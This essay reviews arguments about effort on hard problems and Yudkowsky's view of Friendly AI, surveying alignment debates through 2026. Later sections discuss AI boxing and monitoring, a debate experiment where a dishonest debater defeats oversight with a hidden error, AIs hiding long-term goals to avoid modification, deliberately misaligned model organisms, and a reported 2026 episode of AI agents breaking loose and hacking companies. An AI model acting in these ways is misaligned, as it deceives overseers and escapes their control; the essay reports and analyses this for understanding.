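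These experiments are the best support for the idea that people stop early because they misjudge themselves. The students were wrong about how much they had left, while the truck drivers and the pupils may not have been. The results also make Yudkowsky's distinction between the two kinds of effort less clear, because people who simply kept going came up with less obvious ideas. But a more original idea for dinner is still easy to recognize as an answer, whereas the imaginary brainstormer in Yudkowsky's *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* has plenty of original ideas, none of which works.

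### Problems that take years

All these laboratory tasks last seconds or minutes, and people know what they are supposed to produce. It is easy to say that people should have spent ten more minutes on a list, because they would have given up almost nothing to do so. But spending five more years on a theory could end someone's career, and the experiments don't show whether those years would be as productive as the extra ten minutes.

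People may also give up on long problems because they see no early return, whether or not they believe they have done their best. One reader of *Make an Extraordinary Effort* suggested that most people will work very hard, but only if they see some return fairly soon. He compared working indefinitely without one to a monk's life, and noted that even cultures that believe in enlightenment through lifelong meditation produce few monks.

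*On Really Trying*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, collects stories in which people worked longer or better because they thought a solution existed. The mathematician George Dantzig arrived late to a class, copied two problems from the blackboard and solved them, thinking they were homework. They were famous unsolved problems in statistics. Three players of the arcade game *Ms. Pac-Man* misheard something and thought others had found a way to gather the ghosts on the hardest boards. They worked on it for five days straight and found one. These stories suggest that doubt about whether an answer exists can hold people back, but they too leave out the failures.

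In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues against heroic effort on long, badly defined problems, such as research in which the goal keeps changing and nobody can tell how much work is left. In its first year, GiveWell meant to publish recommendations on five causes by Thanksgiving 2007. Its founders stayed up all night and cut much of what they had planned, but the recommendations for the first cause came out on 6 December and the last ones in about May. Karnofsky says they missed the deadline because they had no idea how much work lay ahead.

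Karnofsky advises people to jog instead of sprinting, and to make at least a little progress on 95% of days. When a problem seems impossible, he recommends solving a different one, which is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's advice. A charity evaluator can often do this, for example by looking for the charities that are best by some imperfect criteria instead of "the best charities", but it doesn't help someone who needs the original problem solved. The two men agree on one point, though. Karnofsky thinks the people he is advising will achieve unusual results mostly by asking unusual questions, not by working unusually hard.

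### What trying hard costs

Bill Atkinson, a programmer at Apple, worked out how to make windows overlap on a screen because he wrongly thought he had seen another company's computer do it. *On Really Trying* includes his story as a success. It also records that he was working so hard that one morning he drove his car into a parked truck and nearly died.

Statistics on overwork are more useful than one accident. The economist John Pencavel studied British munitions workers of the First World War in *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014). Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week and more slowly after that, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than people who worked 56. Factory work is not research, but its output can be counted. In 2021 the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated that working 55 hours or more a week raises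 the risk of a stroke by 35%, compared with working 35 to 40 hours. That estimate comes from observational studies, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the increase.

In his Read the Sequences account of losing at the AI-box game, Yudkowsky writes that the desperation hurt as well as the defeat. He says being a sore loser helps keep him working on impossible problems, but he would reserve the highest level of effort for "very special occasions". The commenter who advised people to be extraordinary in only a few areas and get by in the rest reached the same conclusion because time and energy are limited.

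Choosing those areas takes good judgement, and Elias Schmied argued in 2026 that trying hard makes judgement worse. People who can't be sure whether their work does good or harm need to watch for signs that they are wrong, he says, but the harder they push toward a goal, the more they distort the evidence to justify it and the less time they have to question it. He concludes that, other things being equal, they should try less hard. He thinks this applies most to people trying to improve the distant future, who have much more reason than people working in global health to doubt whether they are helping. His examples include work on AI safety, which might lead to bad regulation or speed up the technology it is meant to make safe.

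Schmied has no measurements either. He relies on his own experience and, more speculatively, on a neuroscience theory that treats desires and beliefs as the same kind of expectation. He doesn't say how much less people should try, and he acknowledges that the arguments for trying harder may outweigh his own.

A commenter agreed with Schmied but pointed out that examining one's own course can also be a form of trying hard. The commenter suggested that people should instead rush less in a direction they have already chosen. This states the advice better, because a tired or lazy person can be just as biased. Schmied replied that consciously trying to be objective may not have the same effect as wanting the result less.

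If he is right, this is a difficulty for Yudkowsky, who asks people to be fully determined to solve a problem without becoming more confident that they will. They would have to keep what they want separate from what they believe, and Schmied doubts they can do that by an effort of will. Karnofsky's remedy is to check in often with someone less attached to the plan, who is more likely to ask how long this sort of work usually takes than whether an incredible effort could still save the plan.

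## Friendly AI as the impossible problem

When Yudkowsky first planned to build an AI, he gave no thought to making it friendly. He recalls in *On Doing the Impossible* that deceiving a superintelligence about the right course of action seemed "obviously impossible and useless". Later he took on Friendly AI as a problem that was "merely extremely difficult".

Both the problem and Yudkowsky's opinion of it had changed. Nobody could expect to fool a mind far cleverer than their own, but an AI's designer doesn't need to fool it if its goals are good from the start. The version of the task he first dismissed was badly described, which fits his view that problems often look impossible because people are confused about them. But clearing up the confusion didn't produce a solution. On 8 October, two days after writing "merely extremely difficult", he wrote that building a Friendly AI is impossible,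 meaning that he could see no way to do it.

He gave some of the reasons in December 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*. A sentence such as "make people happy" can't describe the values a Friendly AI would need, testing can't guarantee that the AI has taken on the values its makers intended, and a single mistake could be fatal.

### What Yudkowsky concluded in 2008

Yudkowsky distrusted any proposal for Friendly AI that seemed to take only an ordinary effort. His examples include plans to keep an AI in a box, to build a community of AIs that is safe as a whole although no member is trustworthy, or to "just make an AI that does X". He says the flaws in each would take a long time to describe, so he gives the general rule that they can't work because Friendly AI is impossible.

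The rule may help someone decide which proposals to read first, but it is a weak argument. If "impossible" means only that nobody has seen a route, calling the problem impossible doesn't refute someone who proposes one. AI companies now rely on later versions of two of the ideas Yudkowsky dismissed. They restrict and monitor their models, which is a form of boxing, and they use AIs to supervise other AIs.

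Yudkowsky's refusal to give a probability of success was honest, but people deciding whether to fund his institute needed at least a rough estimate to compare its work with other ways of reducing the same risk.

Yudkowsky's own plan was a small, privately funded project, the "brain in a box in a basement". By 2013 he was more open to the work happening elsewhere. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, he says this would require a project that was far more worried about the danger than any that then existed, and that had worked that way from the start. He had never had much hope of approaching another project decades later, when it was about to destroy the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe.

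Some people told Yudkowsky that working on Friendly AI was futile because powerful corporations would build the first AIs for profit, or armies would build them as weapons. He answers that he doesn't share their assumptions, but that if he did, he wouldn't shrug and go on his way. He suggests it might be a time to try for something other than the default outcome.

The people who predicted that corporations would build AI were right, since large companies built the leading systems. Yudkowsky's answer was about what to do if they were right, and it left a lot open. Sam Altman, for example, made a similar prediction and tried to change the default outcome, which added another company to the race. In an email to Elon Musk about founding OpenAI, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

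### The small-team plan in hindsight

In 2008 a reader asked for an "outside view", and a participant in a later online discussion of MIRI's chances gave one. The participant argued that a dozen people would have to get ahead of the rest of the world in AI, and that they probably wouldn't succeed even if they were as productive as Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Another participant replied that by this reasoning, nobody you know personally could ever achieve something remarkable, because only people the media picked out afterwards could. But a few people can succeed even if each person's chances are low, so the reply doesn't make MIRI's success any more likely.

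Wei Dai, a pioneer of digital currency and a longtime participant in these discussions, criticized the plan more harshly in 2026. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher, had written a history of the alignment field in which he blamed its leaders and funders for bad strategy. Dai replied that MIRI itself had planned for years to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. He took this as a sign of how bad people are at strategy and philosophy, and said that giving MIRI more money in 2016 would have funded the attempt.

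Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still held the plan in 2016. Dai cited a plan that MIRI had stated in about 2013 and, as far as he could find, didn't clearly retract until much later. He also cited a former employee's account of recruitment for a serious push towards general AI. Ngo's main reply was that the plan "failed gracefully". Its first step was to solve agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is and how it pursues goals, before building anything powerful. MIRI didn't solve it, so it never reached the dangerous part of the plan.

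This also partly answers the reader who thought in 2008 that daring methods are a bad fit for a problem people must solve on the first try. If a daring theory fails, its inventors lose some years, whereas the failure of a daring machine could kill people. But the plan was safe only because it failed early. If MIRI's researchers had wrongly believed their theory was finished, a handful of people would have decided when to switch on a machine that nobody could correct.

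Some of MIRI's other activities had larger effects. Ngo recounts that Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel at an event MIRI co-hosted. Thiel's firm later invested in DeepMind.

### Is alignment impossible in the strict sense?

When he was younger, Yudkowsky used to complain that nobody can prove an AI correct. A 2025 paper by Gabriel Melo and colleagues, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, proves a similar result, that no procedure can correctly decide for every AI whether it is aligned. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s that applies to every non-trivial property of what programs do. The proof assumes that the procedure must handle every possible program, with no limit on memory or running time, and must never be wrong.

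People who build an AI don't need such a procedure. Nobody can write a program that decides, for every other program, whether it will ever stop, but it's easy to see that a program that adds two numbers and prints the answer will stop. Engineers might likewise design a particular AI so that they can prove what they need to know about it. Melo and colleagues recommend doing this by building the AI from parts already proved to be aligned and guaranteeing that it halts. Their theorem doesn't settle whether this is possible for a very capable system, or how to define "aligned" mathematically.

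Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) builds on work that began with Aumann's theorem. Nayebi treats alignment as a conversation in which people and AIs must reach approximate agreement, with high probability, on a list of objectives. He proves that the minimum communication they need grows with the number of objectives and participants, however intelligent the participants are. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and recommends agreeing on fewer objectives.

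In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky asks only for a method with a significant chance of leaving any survivors. This is much less than he had wanted from Friendly AI, and he still considers it too difficult. But he says none of it is impossible in principle. He thinks people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

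Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, writes in *A central AI alignment problem* that a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody seems to be working on the parts of the problem he considers central. He likewise denies that he is pessimistic because the problem is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. MIRI's case therefore doesn't depend on proofs like Melo's or Nayebi's.

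### From solving the problem to stopping it

By 2022 Yudkowsky no longer expected anyone to find the missing ideas in time. On 1 April he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, as Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, but the argument was serious. He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard".

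Yudkowsky later proposed measuring dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so that raising the chance from one in ten thousand to two in ten thousand counts about as much as raising it from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. By this measure, a person can achieve something even if everyone almost certainly dies, whereas in 2008 only a solution counted. This somewhat resembles the "trying to try" he had warned against, but effort counts only if it makes survival more likely, not merely because someone tried. Using the scale also requires the sort of estimate he had declined to give in 2008, at least of whether the odds have gone up.

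Yudkowsky still wanted people to keep the reasons for failure in mind. He warned them not to plan for a more hopeful world than the one they were in, since each convenient assumption makes the plan less likely to matter.

He then turned to politics, and in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He and Soares argued for a halt at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). In *The Problem* (2025), an introduction that both men helped to write, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", but think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

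A halt is consistent with much of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. He still sees no route to a solution, distrusts easy proposals, and refuses to accept the default outcome. But he no longer hopes that a few unusual people could solve the problem while everyone else carries on as usual. He once refused to rely on even a tenth of people being unusual, but a worldwide ban requires many governments to do something unprecedented and keep doing it.

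Perhaps fewer people would have to change their minds than this suggests. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organization Resolution, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an agreement among fewer than ten people could probably slow AI down. He thinks now is the right time. But a temporary slowdown would require less of them than an indefinite ban.

### How hard others think alignment is

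Yudkowsky and Irving debated alignment for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky joking that settling all their disagreements in an hour was an impossible task, "but not as impossible as some". He then said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of "current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. In 2008 Yudkowsky had asked whether Friendly AI was humanly impossible and said he didn't know how to guess. By 2026 he had an answer for institutions like the present ones, but it left open what very different institutions could do.

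But Irving doesn't think the problem is nearly solved. In the podcast interview recorded on 29 June, he had told Tom Reed that the AI companies' methods could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. The companies train models to have a good character, use models to help supervise stronger ones, and watch for bad behaviour. Irving expects a "phase shift" when AI passes human ability, and all the evidence so far comes from before it.

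One of his reasons comes from an experiment Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know them. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. If the honest debater said that something seemed wrong, the dishonest one could ask where. AIs that check each other's work could get stuck in the same way, and Irving says there is still no good solution. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's suspicion of communities of AIs, but an obstacle to one method doesn't show that every method will fail.

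In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a scale for comparing views on how hard it is to align AI. It runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo moon programme, to settling whether P equals NP, and people can spread their probability along it. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, used the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He considers most current models "pretty well aligned", and thinks the problem is no harder than the steam engine if companies only have to remove bad behaviour they can easily detect. But he thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo, and perhaps close to P versus NP.

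Hubinger mainly argues that the hard parts have not arrived yet. People can still read what a model has done and judge it, but they won't reliably be able to do this with a model smarter than they are. He worries most about training AIs on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. These tasks reward gaining resources and power, and an AI that developed its own long-term goals would have a reason to hide them to keep its makers from changing them. In early 2024 he gave this danger a 20 to 25% chance of being catastrophic, and in 2025 it was still his greatest concern.

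Engineers improved steam engines by building them and learning from the failures. Hubinger expects that approach to stop working for AI, so he wants researchers to design a training process that they can trust in advance. They would test it first on "model organisms", which are models deliberately made misaligned. These are the equivalent of the foam sword that a commenter recommended to Yudkowsky's readers. Irving's "phase shift" is a reason to doubt that skill gained on model organisms will carry over to the real problem.

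Even the easier problems have proved troublesome. In a post marking the first anniversary of the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. People detected this behaviour, so it seems to be one of the problems that Hubinger expected companies to handle. The episode counts against his confidence about the easy problems, but it is weaker evidence about whether the hard ones have a solution.

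Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, is more worried about the immediate future. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November, he estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. He thinks no current approach on its own has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and hopes that AIs will find a solution as they improve.

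In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the hope that AIs could solve the problem. They argue that such an AI would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody could trust it until the problem was solved. One critic replied that AIs wouldn't need to be that clever if people could trust them with substantial pieces of research. Hubinger favours using AIs in this way, but points out that people would have to align those AIs first, and might run out of time if companies were racing. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that a takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98% likely.

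Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject the case for doom altogether. They founded Mechanize, which aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), they object that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on stories and analogies, and that their theory predicts little that anyone could check before the catastrophe. This is a fair complaint about the book, but if AI changes sharply when it passes human ability, nobody can test an optimistic theory beforehand either.

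Others are even more optimistic. In *AI Alignment Is Solved*, the researcher Quintin Pope told Liron Shapira that alignment "has been basically solved". A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that today's AIs already show that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimization.

By November 2026 Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, his partner in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), put it above 50%. They agreed the world needs a plan either way, but disagreed about how much it matters that current AIs are mostly "pretty nice". Irving had a similar disagreement in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable, but Irving was not convinced.
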